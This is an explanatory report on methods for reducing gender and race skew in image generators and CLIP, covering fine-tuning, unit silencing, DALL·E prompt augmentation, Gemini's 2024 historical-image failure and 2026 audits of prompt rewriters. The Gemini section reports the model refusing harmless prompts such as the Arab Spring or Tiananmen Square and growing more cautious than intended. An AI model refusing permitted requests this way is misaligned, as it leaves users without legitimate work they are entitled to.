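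Suppose a batch shows 20 men and 4 women. With 24 coin tosses, ten pictures get the goal "woman", ten get "man" and four get none. The four women and the ten most masculine faces can stay unchanged, but the six least masculine men must be changed to women. Further penalties keep each picture close to what the original model generates from the same random noise, and the faces close to real ones.

It was hard to turn this penalty into changes in the weights. The model draws a picture in about 20 steps, each depending on the ones before. When the researchers calculated exactly how the weights affected the finished picture, the effects multiplied from step to step and became so large and erratic that 1,000 rounds of training achieved nothing. Training worked once they left the dependence between steps out of the calculation.

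In the main experiment, the researchers trained only a small set of extra weights, attached to the text encoder, on prompts for 1,000 occupations. Training took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

### How much the skew fell

Shen and colleagues measured skew as the difference between two groups' shares of the pictures, averaged over all pairs of groups. For gender it can reach 1, and 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16. For race they used four groups, so the maximum is 0.5. One group combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers struggled to tell some categories apart. The table shows the results for 50 occupations that weren't in the training prompts.

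| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Corrected for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Corrected for race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

These are large reductions. If the three smaller racial groups have equal shares, a skew of 0.42 means 88% of the pictures show the largest group, and 0.12 means 43% do. The remaining gender skew is partly due to chance. The team measured it on only 60 pictures per job, and with that few, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10.

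Correcting only gender or only race didn't correct the other. After both were corrected, the share of pictures showing people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. The researchers then added a target of 25% for that age group, and its share rose to 24.8% without bringing back the gender and race skews. A developer who uses this method therefore has to list every attribute that matters and choose a target for each.

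The correction was weaker on prompts that didn't follow the training template. On 40 captions from LAION, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", correcting for both gender and race reduced gender skew from about 0.6 to 0.32, but race skew only from 0.39 to 0.30. Some of the remaining gender skew is appropriate, because one caption asks for a "scientist in his lab". For a prompt about a painting of a woman, the corrected model still generated only women. More of them were Asian than before, but the number of Black or Indian women didn't increase similarly.

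### The cost in picture quality

The corrected pictures matched their prompts as well as the originals did, as measured by CLIP. But the lead author looked through pictures for 19 prompts from real users and found that some faces had unnatural skin, some cartoons looked noisier, and the rapper Snoop Dogg was harder to recognise.

Later tests by other teams gave different results for how much the fine-tuning worsens the pictures. They use FID, a score that compares a set of generated pictures with reference pictures, where lower is better. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026), the fine-tuning worsened FID from 120 to 161. In *LightFair* (2025), FID went from 275 to 278 for the version corrected for gender and to 270 for the version corrected for race, all within the margin of error. The tests can't be compared directly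 because their scores for the original model are so far apart.

Shen and colleagues also tried training the noise-removing network along with the text encoder. This reduced gender skew to 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the text encoder alone. But training the noise-removing network could spoil skin texture, and the classifier labelled some of the people in the resulting pictures as one gender when they looked like the other to the lead author. Any change that shifts the classifier's label in the desired direction can reduce the penalty, including small details that don't change how a person looks. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or the prompt.

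### Correcting both parts of the generator

Mansi and colleagues argue that correcting only one part causes a different problem. The noise-removing network was trained with the original text encoder. If a developer changes the encoder, the network receives vectors it wasn't trained on and sometimes draws something other than a nurse.

Their method, CO-ALIGN, changes the text encoder first and then the noise-removing network. In the text encoder, it measures how similar the vector for "nurse" is to the vectors for "male nurse" and "female nurse". It then fine-tunes the encoder until "nurse" is equally close to both, while holding the other two vectors in place. Next it does the same in the noise-removing network, where two concepts count as close if they depend on the same attention weights. An added penalty, the standard one for errors in predicting noise, preserves the rest of what the model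 has learned.

The team compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 pictures for each of four occupations. The skew scores measure distance from the target, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Version | Gender skew | Race skew | FID (gender test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.564 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.198 | 161 |
| CO-ALIGN | 0.032 | 0.043 | 99 |

CO-ALIGN does slightly better on gender and much better on race and picture quality. It also has a better FID than the original model, perhaps because FID is measured over the whole set of pictures, so a more varied set can score better without any single picture looking better.

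The comparison probably favours CO-ALIGN, though, because it adjusts concepts that the developer names in advance, such as "nurse", while Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 jobs and tested on others. Four occupations are also too few to show how well the correction would work for a job that nobody had listed. In a separate experiment on blocking nudity, Mansi and colleagues found that moving one concept also moved related ones, so a correction for nurses might carry over to midwives. CO-ALIGN would need reworking for newer generators with a different architecture.

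*LightFair* changes only the text encoder and takes about a quarter as much training as earlier methods. It moves the vector for a job until it is equally far from the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman in that job. To protect image quality, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the generation process and the corrected one guides the rest. When the switch came much later, the correction had little effect on gender, which fits Dehdashtian and colleagues' finding that the early steps determine who appears in a picture.

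In its own tests, *LightFair* reduced gender skew from 0.73 to 0.30 and race skew from 0.54 to 0.18. Shen and colleagues' method reduced race skew to 0.20 in the same tests, so *LightFair*'s main advantages are efficiency and picture quality. On captions from LAION, *LightFair* reduced gender skew only from 0.61 to 0.48, a smaller improvement than Shen and colleagues reported on a similar set.

All of these methods need access to the model's weights, so they are hard to apply to closed models, as Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) note in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*.

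### Turning down units inside CLIP

A more targeted approach is to find where a model represents gender and weaken only that. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, tried this on CLIP with a *sparse autoencoder*. This small extra network converts CLIP's vector for a picture or text into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each place in the list is called a unit, and ideally each unit stands for something a person would recognise, such as "woman" or "elderly".

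The researchers trained one autoencoder on photographs of faces and another on captions. To find a unit for women, they looked for units that were active for at least 90% of the women in a labelled set but didn't reach that rate for men, and picked the one with the strongest average activity. They set the chosen units to zero, rebuilt the vector and mixed it with CLIP's own:

new vector = α · rebuilt vector + (1 − α) · original vector,

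where α is the strength of the correction. CLIP's own weights don't change, so this is a borderline case of training-level correction. The developer trains a new component and builds it into the model.

They then had CLIP find the 1,000 faces that best matched neutral descriptions of a person. The skew score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the most overrepresented group's share to its fair share. A score of 18.8 means that a group that should make up 50% of the results makes up about 60%. They used ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised categories from ImageNet, to check what else the correction changed.

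| Strength α | Image encoder: skew | Image encoder: accuracy | Text encoder: skew | Text encoder: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0% | 8.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 13.2 | 87.8% |

At a strength of 0.6, which the researchers recommend, correcting the text encoder more than halves the skew and lowers accuracy by less than a point. Correcting the image encoder reduces the skew less and lowers accuracy more. At full strength, the image encoder gets four in ten very easy pictures wrong, and the skew in the text encoder returns most of the way to its original level.

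However, both encoders should start from the same skew, because at a strength of 0 the formula returns CLIP's own vector. Their starting figures differ, and elsewhere the paper gives 21.9 for unmodified CLIP on the same kind of prompt. These discrepancies make the exact size of the change uncertain, though its direction is clear.

The trade-off probably comes from the autoencoder more than from the units. It learned to rebuild vectors for faces, and it may lose much of what distinguishes a church from a petrol pump. As α rises, less of the original vector remains to make up for that loss. A control test by An and colleagues supports this explanation. At full strength in the image encoder, gender skew was 10.6 when they silenced random units and 10.5 when they silenced the gender units. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passing the vector through the autoencoder, which blurs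 gender along with everything else.

The method was more precise for other attributes. Silencing the age units reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random units, and silencing the race units reduced race skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6. But the age units also affected gender, and silencing them raised race skew to 63.0. On a larger CLIP model, correcting the text encoder increased the skew in results for prompts about activities. A developer would have to repeat these checks for every model and attribute, even when the units look easy to interpret.

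### Do systems built on a corrected model benefit?

Developers often build CLIP into larger systems, such as chatbots that answer questions about pictures. If the stereotypes in these systems come from CLIP, correcting CLIP once would help all of them. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether more biased CLIP models lead to more biased systems.

They started with 29 CLIP models and chose ten that were about equally accurate but differed in bias. They connected each one to the same language model through a small network and trained only that network, using the same captions and questions each time. They then measured bias in the ten finished systems, for example by comparing each system's accuracy on questions about pictures of men with its accuracy on questions about pictures of women.

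Across 28 combinations of measures, how the CLIP models ranked by bias never reliably predicted how the finished systems ranked. The strongest correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06, and most were weak. A CLIP model that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people didn't necessarily produce a system that did the same.

The researchers attribute this to the systems becoming alike. They used each model to calculate the similarity of every pair of pictures in a test set, then compared the results between models. The average agreement was 0.940 for the original CLIP models and 0.994 after they were joined to the language model. Because the language model is frozen, every connector has to translate its CLIP model's output into the same form, and with enough training the systems become nearly the same.

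This is good evidence that adaptation can remove differences between base models, but weaker evidence that bias never carries over. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate link. Bias in CLIP is also hard to capture with one number. One model had nearly the lowest gender bias overall but the highest on pictures with guitars. The ten models also just happened to differ in bias, so the study didn't test what happens to a deliberate correction.

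### Language models after a deliberate correction

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) deliberately weakened gender associations to varying degrees in RoBERTa, a language model, then fine-tuned each version to predict people's occupations from online biographies. The correction worked on the base model but hardly changed the finished classifier. At every strength of correction, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

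The make-up of the fine-tuning data predicted the remaining bias much better. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% improvement in how well the classifier recognised women relative to men. Yet balancing those biographies barely helped either. In a second task, spotting toxic comments, the fine-tuned model could still treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity after the researchers had removed every comment containing it from the smaller fine-tuning dataset, because the model had learned that association before fine-tuning.

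So some bias survived from the base model, even though this correction didn't. An earlier study of language models, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), instead fine-tuned the model on one task with a penalty for bias, then fine-tuned it again on another. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a step can reduce bias in later tasks. A correction learned through a similar task may last longer than one applied directly to the word vectors. But Steed and colleagues tested only two classification tasks and warn that their results may not apply to others.

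### Image generators are a different case

None of these transfer studies tested an image generator. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, so correcting the image encoder wouldn't change its pictures. Unlike the systems that Ramos and colleagues built, it also has no frozen language model to make different versions of CLIP produce more similar results.

Shen and colleagues and *LightFair* both show that putting a corrected text encoder into a finished generator, without further training, changes the pictures. If a developer instead trained a new generator around the corrected encoder, most of the benefit would probably disappear. The noise-removing network would still train on pictures captioned "engineer" that mostly show men, and because it can distinguish that word from others, it could relearn the link. None of these studies tested this.

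The most common case may be a small company fine-tuning a corrected generator on its own pictures. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers that found bias in a base model carried over only when the new data were scarce or biased. A few hundred product photographs are scarce data, so both the correction and any remaining stereotypes might survive. With more data the correction might not last, since a short final stretch of training on ordinary data undid much of one correction in Google's CLIP experiments.

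Shen and colleagues have released their corrections as small add-on files. To test whether a correction survives fine-tuning, a researcher could apply one to Stable Diffusion, fine-tune the result on ordinary pictures and count the men and women in its images again. Because the corrections are separate files, people who build on Stable Diffusion get them only if they choose to install them.

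## DALL·E 2 and Gemini: adding diversity at output

A company that runs its image generator as an online service can alter each request before the model receives it, so the correction reaches every user without anyone having to install it. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 2 in 2022, and users found the pictures more varied. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of Black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, and Google blamed its attempt to show a range of people.

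### Words on a sign

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The company applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own test, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

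The effect was probably large, but the figure is hard to interpret. If it compares the shares of users who said so before and after the change, the earlier share was at most one in 12, because the later one can't exceed 100%. Then the rise could have been from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%, and OpenAI published neither share. The test also doesn't show whether the pictures still suited their prompts.

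OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the method, so users tried to work it out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". Any words the service added to the end of the prompt should then appear on the sign. DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

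A spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company refused to let the magazine run its own tests and didn't disclose the full list of words or how the software decided that a prompt was underspecified. The check seems to have been crude, since it let through a change to a stick figure, which has no race to specify.

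Adding words works because generators follow explicit words about gender very reliably, as Seshadri and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. But the model's weights stay the same, so the old skew returns without the added words. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" because it doesn't alter the culture that produced the training data. Balancing a dataset doesn't alter that culture either.

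### DALL·E 3 and rewriting in the open

OpenAI described the rewriting publicly in October 2023, with DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands a user's request into a more detailed prompt, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that the added details would include more diverse people.

The company tried several versions and scored how well each followed its guidelines. The scores mean something only in relation to each other.

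| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Adjusted | None | 64.0 |
| Adjusted | By GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Adjusted | By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the second version. A further rewrite would have gained at least 11 points but would have made the service slower and more complex.

OpenAI also reported that early versions rewrote too much, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. The company warned that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce new biases, possibly including cultural stereotypes. It published this four months before Gemini's failure, so the risk of applying such a correction too widely was already known.

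### Steering the picture instead of the prompt

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, offer an open alternative called Fair Diffusion. It leaves the user's prompt alone and steers the removal of noise, without new data or training. For gender, it works like this:

1. The software looks for the prompt's subject, such as "firefighter", in a table that the user can fill in.
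2. It tosses a coin. The user can also set other odds, such as 70 to 30.
3. Depending on the result, it steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the other way round.

In the notation used earlier for the guidance scale, the model's guess at the noise becomes

guess used = ε(∅) + w · (ε(y) − ε(∅)) + γ,

where γ is the extra push that the software calculates from the two phrases. If the model starts from the same random noise as before, the person's apparent gender changes while the rest of the picture stays much the same. Rewriting a prompt often changes the whole composition.

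The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on over 150 occupations, with 250 pictures for each, and grouped the occupations by whether women were a majority in the matching LAION pictures. In both groups, the median share of women was well away from 50% without steering and between 46% and 54% with it.

The median hides some occupations that remained skewed. Chance explains part of this, since with 250 pictures even a fair coin toss would leave about one occupation in five outside that range. Chance does not explain other failures, such as "dishwasher", for which the model had trouble drawing a person at all, probably because most LAION pictures for the word show the machine. Steering with other phrases generally worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

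Friedrich and colleagues argue that correcting the data limits a model to one idea of fairness, since every other idea would need its own dataset and model. With Fair Diffusion, one user can ask for an even split and another for their country's workforce shares. This is a strong argument when users disagree about the target. But the same control lets a user make a skew worse, as the researchers acknowledge.

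Friedrich and colleagues' other argument is weaker. They point out that when OpenAI filtered the training data for GLIDE, the model stayed biased and became worse at handling unfamiliar prompts. But that filter removed pictures instead of balancing them, and Google later balanced the data for SigLIP without losing quality. Friedrich and colleagues themselves think developers may eventually have to correct every component.

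### A stored direction for "female"

A newer method changes the vector that represents the prompt. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, take the vector for a phrase such as "female doctor", subtract the vector for "doctor", and average the difference over ten occupations. The result is a general direction for "female". They store 14 such directions, covering two genders, four racial groups and their eight combinations. For each new picture, the software picks one at random and adds it:

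new vector = prompt's vector + α · stored direction,

where α sets the strength.

They tested the method on four occupations they hadn't used to calculate the directions, with 100 pictures of each. They measured diversity as *entropy*, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. For gender, 0.08 means a split of about 99 to 1, 0.68 means about 82 to 18, and 0.99 means about 56 to 44. To check that the pictures still showed the right job, they asked three other models whether the person was, for example, a mechanic, and averaged the probability of "yes". The table gives the results for the generator FLUX.1 before and after correction with combined race and gender directions.

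| Occupation | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Recognisable as the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

These gains are large, and the jobs remained almost as recognisable as before, although the table covers only four jobs. Nurses were the hardest to change. In a separate test, it took a strength of about 1.5 to turn nurses into men but only 0.75 to turn carpenters into women, and the researchers used 1.25 for every job in the table. Raising the strength for every job isn't a good solution, because above about 3 the job itself becomes hard to recognise.

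The method has a problem with groups because it adds one direction to a vector that describes the whole picture. Sambandham and Schön warn that the members of "a team of doctors" could therefore all come out with the same race and gender. Race and gender would look balanced across many pictures even if no single team was mixed.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people with the company's Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures it had made, including Black Founding Fathers, a woman as Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier (Michigan Public, 2024). Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of White people when asked. Critics accused Google of bias against White people, and a US executive order on AI neutrality later referred to the inaccurate pictures.

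On Wednesday, February 21, Google said that the feature was "missing the mark", and it suspended image generation the next morning, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*. The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the release had been unacceptable and promised to relaunch the feature within weeks.

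Some of the refusals had little to do with diversity. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, an Associated Press story, describes tests the agency ran on the Friday, in which Gemini declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Google had already paused pictures of people, which may explain some of these refusals. But Gemini explained one refusal as a way to avoid trivialising sensitive topics, which suggests a separate excess of caution.

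The same day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

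### What "tuning" could mean

Raghavan doesn't say whether Gemini added words to prompts, as DALL·E 2 had done. "Tuning" could mean fine-tuning Imagen 2, which would be a training-level correction. It could also mean changing the instructions for the chatbot that passes requests to Imagen 2, or adding a separate rule. OpenAI used the same word for its changes to ChatGPT's written instructions.

Raghavan's account leaves unclear whether Google changed the Gemini app or the underlying image model. He describes the app as separate from Google's underlying AI models and says that Google tuned the "feature", which suggests a change to the product and not to Imagen 2. But he also writes that "the model" became more cautious over time, without saying which model. Gemini therefore shows how an attempt to add diversity can fail, but it isn't clear evidence against output-level correction, since the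 fault may have been in the weights.

### Open groups and fixed groups

Wherever the fault was, this kind of failure can come from a simple rule, such as adding a random race and gender whenever a prompt describes a person and specifies neither.

| Request | Who could be in a suitable picture | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter | Anyone | Reduces the model's skew |
| A White veterinarian with a dog | A White person of any gender | Adds a gender, if the rule recognises "White" |
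| America's Founding Fathers | White men | Makes most of the pictures false |
| A US senator in 1935 | Nearly always a White man | Makes most of the pictures misleading |

The rule checks only the wording of the prompt, which doesn't mention the historical fact that the Founding Fathers were White. It therefore treats both "firefighter" and "Founding Fathers" as underspecified. Adding diversity corrects the images of firefighters, who can be of any race, but makes the images of the Founding Fathers wrong, because they were specific people. Fair Diffusion has the same weakness if a user puts "soldier" in the table without exceptions, because the coin toss would apply equally to a soldier today and a soldier at Waterloo.

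A list of exceptions would help with the Founding Fathers but less with the 1935 senator. The Senate included a woman that year, so a picture of a female senator could be accurate, but a set of pictures in which half the senators are women would misrepresent the Senate. The right share depends on the place and date, and a yes-or-no check for "historical" prompts can't determine it.

Average results can hide the problem. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 requests are for groups that could include both men and women, and 10 are for groups only of men. A rule that adds "man" or "woman" with equal odds improves the balance across the 990 but gets about five of the other ten wrong, which is enough to start a public controversy. If a survey asked users only whether the pictures showed people of diverse backgrounds, as OpenAI's did in 2022, those five could even count as successes.

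### Would balanced training data have prevented it?

Balanced data would probably have produced fewer false pictures than a rule like this, because a model trained on it can still learn from the rest of the caption. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of soldiers. Of these, 100 show German soldiers of the 1940s, all men, and 900 are recent, with 90 women among them. A developer who wants women to be half of all soldiers, and who balances by dropping pictures at random, as Google did for its CLIP models, would keep all 90 women and about 90 of the 910 men:

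| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German soldiers, 1940s | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recent soldiers | 810 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| All soldiers | 910 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The soldiers in the pictures are now evenly split between men and women overall, but every German soldier of the 1940s is still a man. If a model connects the date with the people in the pictures, nothing in them would lead it to draw a 1940s German soldier as a woman.

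The protection isn't complete, though. The model now has ten examples of 1940s soldiers instead of 100. If it learns too little from them, it may apply patterns from soldiers in general, half of whom are women in the rebalanced data. The developer could also repeat the rule's mistake by treating "German soldier, 1940s" as a separate category and setting a target of half women. No weighting can reach that target, because the category contains no women, so the only way to meet Google's constraint exactly would be to delete all the pictures. Somebody still has to decide which groups are open, whether the correction is made in the data or at output.

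None of the studies of balanced data described so far tested historical prompts. The closest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that its developer balanced the data for doctors, yet the model still drew only men for "Iranian doctor". If they are right, balancing the data for a general prompt may not change the images for a more specific one. That misrepresents Iranian doctors, many of whom are women, but the same limit could help keep images of the Founding Fathers historically accurate.

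### A test for both kinds of error

OpenAI has since tested for both problems at once. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with the image generator built into the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI gave both models open prompts, such as "a doctor", and prompts where it expected only one answer, such as "The founding fathers".

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
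| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Open prompts with more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Open prompts with more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Expected people shown, for fixed groups | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better on every row, so a developer doesn't have to give up historical accuracy to get more variety. OpenAI doesn't say what caused the improvement. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o generates the images itself and can use historical information from its training, whereas DALL·E 3 depends on a prompt that ChatGPT writes.

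The scores for fixed groups should be read with some care because OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used, and one of them was "A stereotypical Indian person". A high score on that prompt means the model produced the expected appearance, which isn't the same as historical accuracy.

Open prompts still produce strongly skewed pictures. For 54% of the prompts about individuals, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same gender. The figures for DALL·E 3 seem inconsistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that the people it depicted by default were disproportionately female. The earlier finding came partly from trial users' requests, while the 2025 test used fixed prompts, so the two may describe different mixes of pictures.

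OpenAI said that it would work on the remaining skew in *post-training*, the stage after a model's main training, partly by adding more diverse examples. This would correct the model in training, unlike the words added in 2022. OpenAI also said that there was no single correct balance and that it eventually wanted the default to suit each user's location, whereas it had earlier spoken of matching the world's population. The new target could make the pictures more realistic, but it would also reproduce more of the local workforce's skew.

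OpenAI's later reports don't show whether this worked. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the one for Images 2.5, published in September, give detailed results for blocking forbidden pictures. Neither gives figures for the gender or race of the people the models draw by default.

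## Prompt rewriting in 2026: a correction layer that adds stereotypes

OpenAI added words like "black" and "female" to DALL·E 2's prompts to counter the model's stereotypes. Companies now rewrite prompts mainly to get better pictures. A language model expands the user's few words into a detailed description, which the image generator uses as its prompt. The language model learned from text, so it can add stereotypes that don't come from the generator's training pictures.

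### What happens to the user's words

OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* says that a chat model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises each prompt "for improved performance". In its example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the chat model adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming. Google's Imagen 4 also rewrote prompts by default. In the example in Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, two short phrases about a raccoon in a top hat, painted like a Van Gogh, become a paragraph describing its tuxedo, bow tie and dramatic shadow.

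Developers who connect their own software to these services can read the rewritten prompt, although Google returned it only when the original was under 30 words. They could also turn rewriting off for Imagen 4, but Google warned that this might make the pictures worse. People who use the ordinary websites typically can't do either, according to Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. The researchers had planned to test xAI's generator too, but around March 2026 xAI stopped showing rewritten prompts even to developers.

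### 280 prompts in 31 settings

Urman and colleagues built a set of 8,960 prompts called WORLDVIEW to find out what rewriters add when a prompt names a country. They began with 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", on 14 subjects from housing to policing. They submitted each one in English with no country, and 31 more times with a country or territory added, in a language used there. For example, they submitted "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The 31 pairings cover 15 languages, and some countries appear more than once, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian.

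The team collected rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose the rewriting model and used a small one, GPT-5.4 nano.

One of the prompts was "a person doing sports in Egypt", submitted in Arabic. DALL·E 3's rewriter turned it into a description of someone of Egyptian descent running beside the Nile in Cairo while "the historic pyramids loom in the background". For "an opposition politician in Australia", it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. It turned "a family", a prompt that named no country, into an East Asian mother, a White father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. This appears to result from OpenAI's diversity instructions, so the same rewriting step can counter some stereotypes and add others.

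### Measuring what the rewriter adds

The audit's first measure, *markedness*, is how much naming a country changes the rewritten prompt. A small language model turns both versions into vectors, and the score is

1 − cos(e(p, ∅), e(p, c)),

where e(p, ∅) is the vector for the rewritten prompt with no country and e(p, c) the vector for the one with country and language c. The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way.

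The second measure, *flattening*, is high when a rewriter uses the same few words for a country whatever the subject. The researchers listed the words that each rewriter had added, removed place names, and scored each word by how common it was for one country and how rare for the others. They then averaged two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the country. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words.

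Finally, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each country and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes.

### Snow, chalets and pyramids

The United States had the lowest markedness on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries were nearly as high. Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriters treat the United States as the closest to a default.

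That is plausible, but language may explain part of the gap. The American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts with no country, while the Finnish ones had to be translated. A high score also isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Finland should differ from one with no country specified.

Flattening is better evidence of a problem. It was highest for Swiss and Nordic settings, at 0.55 for Finland in Swedish on GPT-Image-1.5 and above 0.48 for Switzerland in all three languages on every system. Distinctive words made up only 15–22% of the vocabulary added for these settings, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. Rewriters added snow and pine trees to Finnish prompts about politics and advertising. The flattening formula is a little odd because it averages prevalence and spread, so the result can be high when only one of them is, even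 though flattening is defined as requiring both. The spread figures are easier to interpret.

The table gives the four most distinctive words for some of the settings.

| Setting | DALL·E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine | alps, alpine, mountain, snow |
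| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial | picado, papel, talavera, mural |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead |

Lists like these would look stereotyped for almost any country, because the method picks out words that are common for that country and rare for others. The more important measure is how often the words turn up where they don't belong, such as when mountains are added to a Swiss tax office rather than a Swiss landscape.

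The results also don't divide neatly between the West and everywhere else, since two of the most flattened countries, Finland and Switzerland, are rich and European. The rankings of countries were broadly similar across the three systems, but those systems came from only two companies.

OpenAI and Google have since withdrawn all three models or set dates for doing so. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists May 12, 2026 as the date DALL·E 3 left its developer service, and OpenAI set December 1 for GPT-Image-1.5. Imagen was due to shut down from August 17, according to Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. The exact scores therefore describe old products, but the pattern held from January 2025 to April 2026 across quite different rewriters, so newer ones may well share it.

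### Does the rewriting cause the stereotyped pictures?

A stereotyped picture could come from the rewritten prompt or from the image generator, which might have drawn the pyramids anyway. To separate the two, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open generators with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, keeping all other settings the same. They used only the English prompts, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, because a prompt's language can itself change the picture. They then used another model to describe every picture and compared the descriptions.

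Here is how often some words appeared in the descriptions, before and after rewriting:

| Word | Setting | FLUX.2 | SDXL Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Union" (as in Union Jack) | United Kingdom | 11.7% → 40.1% | 2.2% → 18.2% |
| "Decker" (as in double-decker) | United Kingdom | 5.5% → 16.1% | 1.1% → 12.8% |
| "Desert" | Australia | 0% → 14.3% | 1.5% → 9.6% |
| "Arid" | Australia | 2.6% → 13.6% | 2.2% → 11.4% |

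On each generator, 13 words became significantly more common and only one or two became rarer. The descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures were about seven words longer after prompt rewriting, but that can't explain a jump from 12% to 40% in descriptions of roughly 170 words.

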